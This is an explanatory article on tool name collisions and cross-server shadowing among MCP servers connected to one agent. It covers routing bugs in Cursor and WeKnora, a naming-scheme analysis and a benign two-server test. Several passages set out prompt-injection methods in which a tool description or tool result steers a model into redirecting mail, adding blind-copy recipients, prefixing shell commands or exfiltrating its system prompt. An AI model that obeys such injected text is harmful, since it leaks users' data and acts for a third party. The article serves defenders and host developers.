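# Name collisions and shadowing among tools from several servers connected to one agent

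## How servers connected to one agent come to affect each other

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, requests an action, reads the result, and repeats until it can answer the user. The actions come from tools, which are functions that do things like send an email, query a database or read a file. A server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Many agents use tools from several servers at once, often written by people who have never heard of each other.

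If two servers connected to the same agent offer tools with the same name, a call meant for one server may reach the other. Researchers call this a name collision. Text from one server can also change how the model uses another server's tool, which is called shadowing. Both problems can occur even when the affected server has no fault.

Most published work on name collisions and shadowing concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes MCP as the de facto standard for such connections and lists Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor among its adopters.

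### Hosts, clients and servers

According to the official overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, an MCP system has three kinds of participant. The host is the application the user works with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that supplies tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. A client is a component inside the host that holds the connection to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. People often use "client" more loosely. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, uses it for the whole application, as do many security write-ups.

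Suppose a user has connected two servers to an assistant. One, from the user's email provider, offers a tool named `send_email`. The other, from an unknown author, offers a tool named `add`, which adds two numbers. The pairing comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), in which the security company Invariant Labs used a doctored `add` tool to make a coding assistant send a user's mail to the wrong address.

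For each tool, the server supplies a definition: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's parameters. The definition of `add` would contain the name, a description such as "Adds two numbers", and two whole-number parameters. The description can contain any text. As Shen and colleagues point out, MCP does not validate it, and each parameter in the schema can have its own equally unrestricted description, which the model also reads.

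### One request, step by step

Say the user asks the assistant to add up two invoices and email the total to a colleague, Maria. The request needs both servers.

1. Through its two clients the host sends each server a `tools/list` request. The email server replies with the definition of `send_email`, the arithmetic server with the definition of `add`. Neither server receives the other's reply.
2. The host joins the replies into one list, a "unified tool registry" in the wording of the official overview.
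3. The host sends the model this list, the system prompt (the standing instructions from the application's developer) and the conversation so far. Together they make up the context, meaning all the text the model reads before its next step.
4. The model answers with the name of a tool and the arguments for it: `add`, with the two invoice amounts.
5. The host looks up which server the name belongs to and sends that server a `tools/call` request with the arguments. This lookup is routing.
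6. The arithmetic server returns the sum. The host adds it to the conversation and sends the model the longer context. The model now answers with `send_email`, Maria's address and a short message, and the host routes the call to the email server.

The model only produces text that names a tool. Ordinary code in the host handles all contact with the servers, and that code does not interpret the tool descriptions.

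An earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol project's overview includes a few lines of pseudo-code for merging tools from several servers. The host goes through its connections, adds each server's tools to a single list, and later finds the right server from the tool's name alone. The names have no prefix or other mark of origin. The pseudo-code is teaching material that hosts don't have to follow, but it shows how easily merging the lists can obscure which server a tool came from.

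According to *Define tools*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer has written. The description of `add`, written by a stranger, is therefore in the same prompt as the developer's own instructions.

Some hosts do not load every tool definition at the start. In Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices*, the project's developers call full loading naive for a host with hundreds of tools, because the definitions can fill most of the context before the user's message arrives. They estimate that full loading uses about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the alternative, progressive discovery, uses about 2,000. Under progressive discovery, the host still fetches every definition but holds them back and gives the model a search tool.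 The model searches, reads names and brief descriptions, and requests the full definitions of the tools it wants. The developers suggest switching to this method once definitions exceed a threshold, such as 1% to 5% of the context window. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar search for GPT-5.4 and later models. Shen and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they write that MCP requires a host to present all available tools to the model.

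Progressive discovery changes which servers can affect each other. If the user only wants to send a mail, the full description of `add` may never enter the context. It makes no difference for the invoice request, because the model will look up both tools. The method is meant to save tokens and improve tool selection, and a tool's author can still write a description that turns up in many searches.

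### What the protocol keeps apart

The third of four design principles in the July 2026 release of Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each server should receive only the context it needs. The host keeps the full history, controls any interaction between servers, and enforces the boundaries.

In the example, this means the arithmetic server receives only two numbers, not the user's request, Maria's address or the text of the mail. It has no channel to the email server and cannot send it a `tools/call` request, and its author cannot learn from the exchange that an email server is there. A crash or an ordinary bug in one server affects only that server's connection.

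Running servers as separate processes does not sandbox them, however. Shen and colleagues note that MCP servers often run with the privileges of the user or application that hosts them. An arithmetic server installed on the user's laptop may be able to read the user's files, including the host's configuration file, which Invariant Labs observes typically contains credentials for other servers. An attacker who can run unrestricted code on the machine has little need to influence the model. Influence through the model matters most when the suspect server is remote or confined, or when its code is clean and only its description is harmful.

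The isolation principle restricts what reaches a server, but tool definitions travel from the server to the host and then to the model. The same architecture page makes the host responsible for managing "context aggregation across clients". The separation therefore holds only as far as the host, which deliberately undoes part of it because the model must read both definitions to add the invoices and mail the total.

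### The model as a relay

*Jumping the line*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2025, explains how one server can affect another through the model. Before the agent can use a server's tools, the client has to ask the server for them, and the host puts the server's descriptions into the model's context. A description can contain instructions, which the model may follow while using another server's tools. A hostile server therefore needs no connection to its target, because the model acts as what the firm calls "a message relay and execution proxy".

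With the two servers, the unknown author can write a sentence in the description of `add` about how to fill in the address whenever the agent sends mail, even though the author cannot send the email server anything. If the model follows that sentence, it composes a `send_email` call with the attacker's address. The host delivers the call because it is well formed and goes to the right server. Every message has travelled over a permitted connection, and the email server cannot detect that a third party influenced the arguments.

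Information can leave by the same relay, as in the mail case, where it goes out through the trusted tool. The arithmetic server's author can instead give `add` an extra text parameter and ask the model to fill it with something from the conversation. The data then goes straight to the arithmetic server, but only if the model calls `add`.

Trail of Bits tested the idea with a tool description that told the model to put an extra command before every shell command it issued. The extra command would have let anyone on the machine read and write to the user's home directory. The applications and models the firm tried, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while working with other tools. This shows that one tool's description can change how a model uses other tools. It doesn't show how often current models would comply, because the firm published neither the number of trials nor a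 success rate, and the models date from early 2025.

The timing troubled Trail of Bits most, and it explains the title. The main safeguard in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is consent when a tool is called. Under the specification, a human should always be able to deny the call. But a tool's description takes effect when the host loads the tool list, before there is any call to deny. When a dialog does appear, it concerns a call to the trusted tool. Trail of Bits adds that people tend to consult assistants about tasks at the limit of their competence, where they would struggle to notice a small malicious change in a command. In the firm's account, two promises fail together: that a tool can do harm only when it is invoked, and that a compromised server can damage only its own part of the system.

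Whether this is a flaw in MCP is disputed. Trail of Bits calls it architectural. Willison argues that it arises whenever a model with tools reads text from an untrusted source, and is not inherent to the protocol. This is the general problem of prompt injection (text in the model's input that poses as instructions). His example is a server that connects an agent to WhatsApp. Even with no hostile server connected, a stranger could send the user a message containing instructions, and the agent might follow them.

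*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that prompt injection is old but that particular choices in MCP amplify it. One of these is sampling, a feature through which a server could request a model completion from the host and so send the model a prompt the server had written. The MCP project deprecated sampling in the July 2026 version of the protocol, which will eventually close that route, but tool descriptions remain another. Willison's argument matters for anyone choosing how to connect servers, because switching to another tool protocol with the same merged context would leave the email server just as exposed.

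### Names and text

Two routes of influence run through the host, and they fail in different ways.

Servers can affect each other through the names of their tools. The MCP specification requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server. It says that collisions are to be expected when a host combines several servers, gives the example of two servers that each offer a tool called `search`, and recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for instance with a prefix. Suppose the arithmetic server also offered a tool called `send_email`. If the host adds nothing to the names, a call to `send_email` could refer to either server's tool. The host's code then determines which one runs, even if the model and the user both intended the email provider's, though a developer can read, test and correct that code.

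The other way servers affect each other is through text, and the model resolves any conflicts. It reads the description of `add` alongside the user's request and everything else in its context, and all of this influences its next call. Nobody sets how much weight each part gets, and the result can differ between models, wordings and runs. The call still goes to the server the model chose, but another server's text may have suggested the arguments.

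Some tool names seem to collide, but the host can tell them apart. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a tool called `generate_support_incident` to compete with a legitimate `create_support_ticket`, hoping the model will choose the new tool because the attacker promises more in its description. A prefix would not prevent this, since the model picks the wrong tool and the host calls it as instructed. The same catalogue mentions names spelled with Unicode characters that look identical to ordinary letters, so a person would read two different names as the same. A host that enforced the specification's recommended character set (unaccented letters, digits, underscore, hyphen and dot) would reject the Unicode lookalikes.

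Hosts can also keep some text away from the model. The MCP developers' best-practice guide describes programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short script that passes one tool's results to the next inside a sandbox. The model reads only the script's final output, so instructions in an intermediate result are less likely to reach it. The servers still affect each other through the data, and the developers warn that results from one server are untrusted input to another.

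### Two meanings of "shadowing"

The literature uses "shadowing" for both routes. In the taxonomy of Shen and colleagues, entry MCP-13, "Tool Shadowing / Name Spoofing", covers an attacker registering a tool whose name or description makes the model prefer it to a legitimate one. Their examples include two servers with the same tool name. Entry MCP-14, "Cross-Server Tool Shadowing", covers hidden instructions from one server that stay in the context and change how the agent uses a trusted server's tools. In their example, a weather server's text causes the agent to add a blind-copy recipient to outgoing mail.

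The paper does not keep to this division, which would otherwise be workable. Its summary table defines MCP-14 differently from the text, as an extension of name collision in which a malicious server overrides trusted tools "via name conflict". The two definitions call for defences that have little in common. Shen and colleagues knew that inconsistent terms were a problem, since they cite "Name Collision" and "Shadowing Attack" as an example from earlier work.

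Other writers are split between the same two meanings. Invariant Labs uses "shadowing" for descriptions that change how the agent handles another server's tool. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences against MCP attacks belong, uses it for a tool or server that closely imitates a trusted one. Elena Cross, whom Willison quotes, wrote of a malicious server that can "override or intercept" calls to a trusted one, which fits either meaning. Shen and colleagues also list "Shadow MCP Servers", but these are servers run without authorisation, which is a different subject.

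From here on, shadowing means that text from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. A name collision means that two tools have the same name, whether or not anyone planned it. A scanner advertised as detecting "tool shadowing" may compare names, look for imitations, or search descriptions for instructions about other tools, so a buyer has to find out which it does.

### What an attacker needs, and where an attack could stop

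The usual threat model assumes an attacker with modest capabilities. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sets up a server with instructions in its tool descriptions, or takes over a legitimate server, and a user connects to it. The client requests the tool list, stores the descriptions without checking them, and passes them to the model, which then calls a tool with harmful arguments or does something nobody requested. A server's owner can also change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, so checking the definition once does not rule out the attack.

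This attacker wants either to obtain data that passes through another server or to make that server act. The attacker does not control the host's code, the model, the system prompt, the user's words or the email server. The attacker also may not know which other servers are present, but can safely guess that some agents have a tool called `send_email`.

Someone who controls no server can still get text into the context by putting it in an incoming message, a web page or a file in a public code repository that an honest server will fetch. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) distinguishes a tool's description, which the model takes in as trusted context, from the server behind the tool, which is ordinary code with ordinary bugs such as command injection. The table leaves those bugs out.

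| Form of influence | What the attacker must control | Does it need a call to the attacker's tool? | Layer that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental collision | Nothing; there is no attacker | No attacker's tool exists; the harm comes when a call reaches the wrong server | Host, when it merges the lists and routes calls |
| Deliberate collision | A tool name on a connected server | Yes, the host must misroute a call to it | Host; a registry can refuse known names earlier |
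| Shadowing by description | The definition of any tool the host loads into the context | No | Registry or a check before connection; host, by limiting what enters the context and checking arguments; the model may also disregard the text |
| Shadowing by tool result | Text in a result, from the attacker's own server or from data an honest server fetches | A call to some tool must return the text, but it can be an honest server's tool | Host or client, before the result reaches the model and again before the next call; the model may also disregard the text |

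The third column matters to anyone who reads logs after an incident. The description of `add` can cause an agent to send mail to the wrong person even if `add` never appears in the call log. A tool result can at least be traced to a logged call, though that call may have happened much earlier, since results stay in the conversation. In one *MCP-38* scenario, a network tool's response contains a request for a copy of the next file the agent reads, and the agent later complies using a different server's tool.

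Tool results can be hard to check. The MCP specification advises clients to validate them before they reach the model, and a server can publish an output schema for clients to validate against. A schema works well for `add`, whose result should be a number. But an email server's results are largely sentences written by strangers, and a malicious sentence satisfies the schema as well as any other.

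The table assigns layers somewhat differently from Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who divide an MCP system into six layers (model provider, host, client, server, network, and the registries that distribute servers) and assign each attack to the earliest one that could prevent it. Their scheme assigns imitation of trusted tools, squatting on their names and poisoned descriptions to the registries. This is sensible for a description that is plainly malicious when read alone. But a registry examines one server at a time, and users can connect servers that no registry has listed. An arithmetic server with a tool called `send_email` is odd on its own, but it becomes a problem only when an email server is connected too. The host is the first component that holds both definitions, so it is the first that can detect a collision.

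The host is also poorly defended. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared thirteen existing defences with the attacks in their taxonomy, and the best, a gateway product, covered 38% of the attacks assigned to the host. They judged coverage by each product's design and did not run the attacks, so the share stopped in practice could well be lower.

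## Finding out where a call goes when two tools share a name

### How common shared names are

Tool authors tend to pick short, obvious names, and different authors often pick the same ones. *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research, covers servers from two public registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. The researchers started each server and recorded its tools. They dropped servers that were empty or failed to start and merged those with identical features, which left 1,470 servers and 12,643 tools. Of these tools, 775 (about 6%) had names that collided. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers. The next most common were `get_user` and `execute_query` (11 each), `list_tables` (10), `update_task`, `generate_image` and `send_message` (9 each), and `execute_command`, `list_tasks` and `search_files` (8 each).

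*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with "repeated tool names" in 7,894 of 10,831 servers, or 73%. GPT-4o-mini compared each tool's description with that tool's own code and sorted the problems it found into categories. That step does not compare names across servers, so the 73% is not a collision rate. The category also seems to include generic names such as `get_data` and names that only overlap in meaning.

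Tools that share a name seldom share a description. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools. Only 0.4% of the tools repeated another tool's name and description exactly, and no two authors had written nearly identical descriptions. A model that sees both definitions can therefore usually tell two `search` tools apart, but this doesn't help if the host looks up the server by tool name alone.

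How likely is a collision in one person's setup? Suppose someone picks ten servers at random from Microsoft's survey. Each has a probability p = 32/1,470, or about 0.022, of offering a `search` tool. The chance that two or more of them do is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ ≈ 1 − 0.802 − 0.179 = 0.019,

or about 2%. Counting all ten of the most common names, the chance of at least one collision among them is still below 4%.

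Few people choose servers at random, though. They connect servers that suit one kind of work, and such servers have similar tools. Users of the code editor Cursor have reported clashes between GitHub and the project tracker Linear (both offer `list_issues`), between GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian (`get_file_contents`), and between the database services Airtable and Supabase (`list_tables`). Others connect the same server twice, for two accounts or two customers, and then every tool name collides. Microsoft's survey leaves out this case because the researchers merged identical servers. Choosing servers deliberately also prevents some collisions, since someone who already has a web search server has little reason to add a second. But 2% is probably far too low for a set of related servers, and it doesn't account for an attacker who copies a name on purpose.

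### What a host can do with a duplicate

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a tool's identity as the pair of its server and its name. A flat list keeps only the name. When a second tool arrives with a name already in the list, the host has four options.

| What the host does | What the user sees | What an attacker gains by copying a name |
|---|---|---|
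| Refuses the duplicate | An error at start-up or on each request, until someone removes or renames a tool | No calls, but a way to stop the agent working |
| Keeps the first | Often nothing; calls meant for the later tool reach the earlier one, and may fail on a wrong parameter | Every call under that name, if the attacker's server loads first |
| Keeps the last | Often nothing; a tool that worked yesterday may behave differently after someone adds a server | Every call under that name, if the attacker's server loads last |
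| Keeps both under longer names | Two tools, such as `mail_send_email` and `math_send_email` | No calls through the name alone; the model must choose the attacker's tool |

A name collision is easiest to notice when the software rejects it with an error. Microsoft cites OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, which raises an error when two servers share a tool name. In *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*, a user of the automation program n8n describes connecting two copies of a server for Grafana, a monitoring dashboard, one for development and one for production. n8n stopped with the message "You have multiple tools with the same name".

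A model provider may reject duplicate tool names even if the host accepts them. In a bug report on OurWorld's code-hosting site, an agent sent its full tool list to several models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the request because it contained `agent_run` twice. The other models rejected the same list for different reasons, such as its length. The user saw only an internal error.

Whether an agent uses the first or the last tool with a shared name may be an accident of how the code was written. Code that searches a list and stops at the first match uses the first tool. Code that stores tools in a dictionary under their names uses the last, because each new entry replaces the old one. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) documents both patterns in frameworks where agents call other agents by name. Google's Agent Development Kit returned the first match, while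 in AutoDev a later agent replaced an earlier one and its connection. The Google tests showed calls reaching the wrong agent, but they did not show that an outsider could plant a duplicate name in a deployed Google Cloud project.

With either rule, safety depends on the order in which the servers load. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) tested this with a client that repeated one payment task while a legitimate server and an attacker's server offered the same tool. When the client took the first match and the legitimate server came first, none of 100 calls went to the attacker. A second client kept both tools and picked the one whose description best matched the task. When the descriptions matched equally well, it chose at random and sent some calls to the wrong server, so a client like this can pass a single test and still send the next call to the wrong place.

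Keeping both tools under longer names avoids the dependence on order. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prefixes tool names with unique identifiers. The code editor Zed adds the server's identifier only when two names clash. Until Zed (2025) released a fix that July, tools with a shared name did not work there at all. The longer names then caused another fault, which Camp (2026) addressed in *agent*, a patch for Zed. A user had named a server "Azure DevOps", and the space ended up in the tool's name. Anthropic's API does not allow spaces there, so the request failed.

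For a longer name to work, the host must also use the whole name when it looks up the server for a call, which Cursor did not do.

### Cursor: the right name, the wrong server

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, checked whether hosts carry out the calls that models make. They tested four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) with three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), using local servers they wrote themselves. Claude Desktop supported only Claude Sonnet 4, which left ten pairs of host and model, and they ran each experiment five times on every pair. They used OpenAI's logs to compare the tool the model named with the tool the host ran. Five runs are enough to show that a failure can happen, which was their aim, but not to estimate a rate.

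They found misrouting only in Cursor. Cursor gave the tools different names, made of `mcp_`, the server's name and the tool's name, and the model chose between them correctly. But Cursor ignored the prefix when it made the call, so it always called the tool that came first in its tool list, which followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file.

One published log shows a misrouted call from request to confirmation. Two servers, `email-mcp-server` and `mcp-tools`, offered `send_email`, and each returned a different confirmation. A user asked for a short greeting to be sent to a particular address. The model called `mcp_mcp-tools_send_email`, which belonged to the second server in the list, but the confirmation came from the first. The model had made no mistake, so a better model would not have prevented the error.

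An attacker could exploit this behaviour by getting a server to the top of the file. If the arithmetic server from the earlier example also offered `send_email` and were listed first, it would receive Maria's address and the text of the mail, and it could reply that the mail had been sent. The user would see little evidence that the call had gone to the wrong server. In *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the chat showed the intended server's name while the call ran on another server.

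Li and Gao reported the problem to Cursor, which acknowledged it and classed it as a functional issue. That fits an accidental name clash, but it understates the risk because the same code determines which server receives the call when one of them is malicious.

*MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures* describes a user of version 0.48.2 who tried to read an Obsidian note and got an error about a missing `owner`, a parameter that only GitHub's tool requires. The user suggested adding prefixes to the tool names. By version 0.49.6 the names had prefixes, but *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly* reports that calls still reached the wrong server. A call to Linear's `list_issues` went to GitHub, and reversing the order of the two servers in the configuration sent GitHub calls to Linear instead.

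These users were lucky that the two tools took different parameters, so the wrong server rejected the call. *MCP Server Tool Collision* describes the same kind of rejection with Airtable and Supabase. If the parameters match, the wrong server runs the call. *CRITICAL BUG*, a report from November 2025, describes this happening to a user who was running commands with full administrator rights on several machines. Each machine had its own server with the same tools, and commands for one machine ran on another. The user suspected that Cursor was storing the bare tool name somewhere instead of the full one. A Cursor staff member replied that this analysis looked accurate and passed the report on as critical.

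Whether Cursor has since fixed the bug depends on the version and on the kind of server:

- In *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name*, version 2.2.44, built in late December 2025, still sent queries for two accounts on the data platform Snowflake to just one of them. The user proved it by asking each server which account it was using. Another user then found that version 2.3.21, built on 2 January 2026, worked, and the first user confirmed that 2.3 had solved the problem.
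- A user of version 2.3.34 had one remote server for each customer of a business system, and all calls still went to a single customer. In that thread, *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, staff said that the fix had arrived in 2.3.21 but that every confirmation so far concerned local servers. One other user reported no trouble on 2.3 and wondered whether the model was choosing badly.
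- The complaint about the misleading chat display concerned version 2.3.41, built on 16 January. Staff answered that version 2.4 should fix it. The thread contains no confirmation from anyone who had updated.

The fix worked for some local servers in January 2026, but the only evidence for remote servers is a promise. Anyone who uses Cursor with two copies of one server should test the installed version before relying on it for important work.

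Staff and users suggested several workarounds. Running one server at a time removes the clash. Renaming the tool in one server's code also works, because the bare names then differ. In the November report, adding `_linux` to one of the names sent the calls to the right place. Renaming the server in Cursor's settings doesn't help, because it changes only the prefix, which Cursor was ignoring. If the user can't edit a server's code, a small proxy between the host and the server can rename the tools before they reach Cursor.

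### WeKnora: the older service wins

WeKnora is a framework from the Chinese company Tencent for searching and interpreting documents with a language model. In March 2026, a flaw in how it handled tool names was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-30856. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-30856 Detail*, describes the flaw as a combination of tool name collision and indirect prompt injection. GCVE's *GHSA-67Q9-58VJ-32QX* (2026) reproduces the full advisory, including the faulty code.

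WeKnora calls a connected server a service. It cleans up each tool's name and its service's name, combines them into a key of the form `mcp_{service}_{tool}`, and stores the tool in a registry under that key. The registry does not check whether the key is already in use, so a second tool with the same key silently replaces the first.

The loading order determines which tool survives. WeKnora loads services from newest to oldest, so the oldest loads last and overwrites any newer service with the same key. This protects a user who adds an unknown service to an existing set, because the legitimate service is older. An attacker therefore needs the malicious service to be the older one. In the attack suggested in the advisory, instructions for the malicious service tell the user to delete an existing integration first. The user adds the malicious service and later restores the legitimate one,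 which is now newer, so the malicious service overwrites it.

The advisory's demonstration uses a legitimate web search service, `tavily`, with a tool `extract`, and a malicious server with two tools. One malicious tool looks harmless, but its result contains an instruction to call `tavily_extract`, which is the name of the other. According to the advisory, the legitimate `extract` and the malicious `tavily_extract` both end up under the key `mcp_tavily_extract`. When the model calls the malicious `tavily_extract`, the result contains further instructions that lead the model to send its system prompt and context to the attacker through a web-fetching tool.

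The printed code does not produce that result. The advisory never names the malicious service, but its name goes into the key along with everything else. Take `analytics` as an example:

| Service | Tool | Key |
|---|---|---|
| `tavily` | `extract` | `mcp_tavily_extract` |
| `analytics` | `tavily_extract` | `mcp_analytics_tavily_extract` |
| `analytics_tavily` | `extract` | `mcp_analytics_tavily_extract` |

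The first two keys differ, and no other service name would make them equal. Whatever the malicious service is called, its key contains that name and an extra underscore in front of `tavily_extract`. Even an empty name leaves two underscores in a row. (This assumes that the clean-up function, whose code the advisory does not print, leaves plain letters and underscores alone.)

Two keys are equal only if the joined text after `mcp_` is the same. This can happen when two services have names that become identical after the clean-up and each has a tool with the same name. To capture `extract` from a service called `tavily`, the attacker would need a service whose name also cleans up to `tavily`, with a tool called `extract`. WeKnora would also have to accept the second service under that name.

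The other possibility is that the boundary between service and tool falls in a different place, as in the last two rows of the table, where a malicious service `analytics` with a tool `tavily_extract` collides with a legitimate service `analytics_tavily` with a tool `extract`. The underscore is both the separator and an ordinary character in names, so the key doesn't show where the service's name ends. Cursor's November report had described the same ambiguity in Cursor's names as a problem.

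The vulnerability is therefore real, but the attack needs a more specific choice of names than the advisory suggests. The demonstration could also have succeeded without a collision. If the model's list had two different keys ending in `tavily_extract`, the model could have picked the attacker's tool when told to call `tavily_extract`, and unique keys would not have prevented this.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity (5.9 out of 10) and lists every version before 0.3.0 as affected. The release notes for 0.3.0, which NewReleases reproduces, include a change to "MCP tool name and description handling for security". They do not explain how the new version builds its keys or handles duplicates.

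### A test with two dummy servers

A user can find out how a host treats duplicates without any attack text or real data. The test needs two servers that offer a tool of the same name and return different replies. One short Python script can serve as both:

```python
import sys
from mcp.server.fastmcp import FastMCP

label = sys.argv[1]
mcp = FastMCP(label)

@mcp.tool()
def which_server() -> str:
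    """Return this server's label."""
    return f"reply from {label}"

mcp.run()
```

The configuration starts the script twice under different labels. This version is for hosts that use the common `mcpServers` format, and it relies on `uv`, a program that runs Python scripts together with the packages they need:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "alpha": {
      "command": "uv",
      "args": ["run", "--with", "mcp<2", "python",
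               "/path/to/dummy.py", "alpha"]
    },
    "beta": {
      "command": "uv",
      "args": ["run", "--with", "mcp<2", "python",
               "/path/to/dummy.py", "beta"]
    }
  }
}
```

1. Disable all other servers, restart the host and open a new chat.
2. Ask the agent to call `which_server` on `alpha`, and then on `beta`. Repeat this about five times.
3. For each call, write down the full tool name the model requested and the reply that came back.
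4. Put `beta` before `alpha` in the configuration, restart the host, open another new chat and repeat the calls. The new chat matters because Cursor's staff suspected that routing might persist within a session.

The requested name matters as much as the reply. If the model requested `alpha` but the reply came from `beta`, the host misrouted the call, whereas if the model requested `beta` by mistake, the host routed it correctly. Some hosts show the requested name in the chat, but a log of the model's output is better evidence if available.

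| Result over both orders | Likely behaviour of the host |
|---|---|
| The requested server always answers | It keeps both tools and routes by server |
| The first-listed server always answers | It keeps the first |
| The last-listed server always answers | It keeps the last |
| The same server answers in both orders | It orders servers by something else, such as name or date of creation |
| An error appears and no call goes through | It, or the model provider, refuses duplicates |
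| The answers vary for the same request | It may be breaking ties at random; check the requested names |

The second order is necessary because, with only one, a host that always calls the first-listed server will pass if the tester happens to ask only for that server. If a host sorts servers by creation date, as WeKnora did when loading services, editing the file may have no effect. The tester then has to delete both servers and add them again in the opposite order.

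The result applies only to the host version and connection type tested. Both have mattered in Cursor, so anyone who uses remote servers should repeat the test over HTTP, with each copy of the script on its own port. With two copies of a real server, a harmless query can identify which one received the call, as the dummy reply does in the test. The Snowflake user's question about the current account works well because it changes nothing and the correct answer differs between the two servers.

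A second round can test for the WeKnora fault, using one server named `demo` with a tool called `one_ping` and another named `demo_one` with a tool called `ping`. A host that joins server and tool names with a single underscore will name both tools `demo_one_ping`, even though neither the servers nor the tools share a name.

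## Choosing names that cannot collide

Cursor made distinct names for its tools but then ignored them, while WeKnora could give two tools the same name. A host can prevent the second kind of fault if its names meet one condition.

A host knows each tool by a pair: the server *s* that offers it and the name *t* that the server gave it. From this pair the host builds the name that the model sees, f(s, t). Different pairs must always get different names:

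if f(s₁, t₁) = f(s₂, t₂), then s₁ = s₂ and t₁ = t₂.

A rule with this property is injective, so the host can reverse it to get from the name the model returns to the only server that should receive the call. The host's own built-in tools also need names that f never produces.

### Why joining with an underscore fails

WeKnora's ambiguity affects any host that joins server and tool with an underscore. If a user connects one server as `git`, with a tool `hub_search`, and another as `git_hub`, with a tool `search`, the host gets:

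- `git` + `_` + `hub_search` = `git_hub_search`
- `git_hub` + `_` + `search` = `git_hub_search`

If an underscore separates the server name from the tool name, a joined name with k underscores can be split in up to k ways, because any of them might be the separator. Tool names such as `get_file_contents` already contain multiple underscores.

This kind of collision can happen only if one server's name begins with the other's name followed by an underscore, which limits the servers an attacker can imitate. An attacker who writes the `git` server can call a tool `hub_search` to imitate `search` on `git_hub`, but can't do the same to a server called `linear`. The user normally picks the server names, although an attacker's installation instructions can suggest one.

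Doubling the underscore makes accidents rarer without removing the ambiguity. Server `git_` with tool `search` and server `git` with tool `_search` both become `git___search`.

### Ways to keep names apart

One remedy is to ban the separator from server names. The first underscore in the joined name then marks the end of the server's name, and the tool's name can contain more underscores. In the example, the user would rename `git_hub` to `github`, which gives `git_hub_search` and `github_search`. If the separator is a double underscore, a server's name must not contain two underscores in a row or end in an underscore. The ban is practical because users choose the server names but not the tool names.

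A separator that no tool name contains would be better still, but the model providers restrict which characters a name can use. *[MCP] Sanitize MCP tool names to ensure they are compatible*, a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, records that OpenAI's interface accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Camp quotes the same set for Anthropic's interface. MCP allows all of these characters in tool names, so any of them could already appear in one. Google's interface also accepts dots and colons, according to the guide to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A colon would work there because MCP's recommended set excludes it, but Gemini CLI joins names with single underscores.

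With escaping, nobody has to rename anything. The host could write each underscore in a server's name as `_u` and join the server and tool names with a double underscore. The example becomes `git__hub_search` and `git_uhub__search`. Every underscore in an escaped server name has a `u` after it, so the first double underscore must be the separator, and the host can recover both names exactly. But escaped names are longer and harder to read.

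A lookup table works with any naming scheme. The host records which server and tool each name stands for, and checks the table before adding an entry. If `git_hub_search` is already there, the host rejects or renames the second tool. Without that check, a later entry can overwrite an earlier one, as in WeKnora. An MCP client in Google's Skia code has the same problem if clean-up gives two tools from one server the same name.

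A host can also identify servers by random codes. The library in Cloudflare's *MCP client API* gives each connection a random eight-character code unless the developer supplies a readable one. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible codes, so the chance that any two of 100 connections share one is about 2 in 100 billion. All codes have the same length, so the host knows where each one ends. But neither the model nor a user who has to approve a call can tell from a random code which server it identifies, and Cloudflare recommends readable codes for connectors.

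A hash is a fixed-length code that a program computes from some text. The same text always gives the same hash, so names built this way don't change when the host restarts. The host has to hash the server name and tool name as a pair, such as the list `["git", "hub_search"]`. If it hashed the joined text `git_hub_search`, the tool `hub_search` on server `git` would get the same hash as the tool `search` on server `git_hub`. The hash must also be long enough to prevent an attacker from finding a match by trying many tool names. If the host keeps only eight hexadecimal digits (32 bits), matching a chosen target takes about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage.

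The cleanest solution is to keep the server and tool names separate. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (2026), OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 on can return them in two fields, `namespace` and `name`. The pairs in the example then differ without any separator. A host can only do this if the model provider's interface has a separate field for the server.

### What breaks a good scheme

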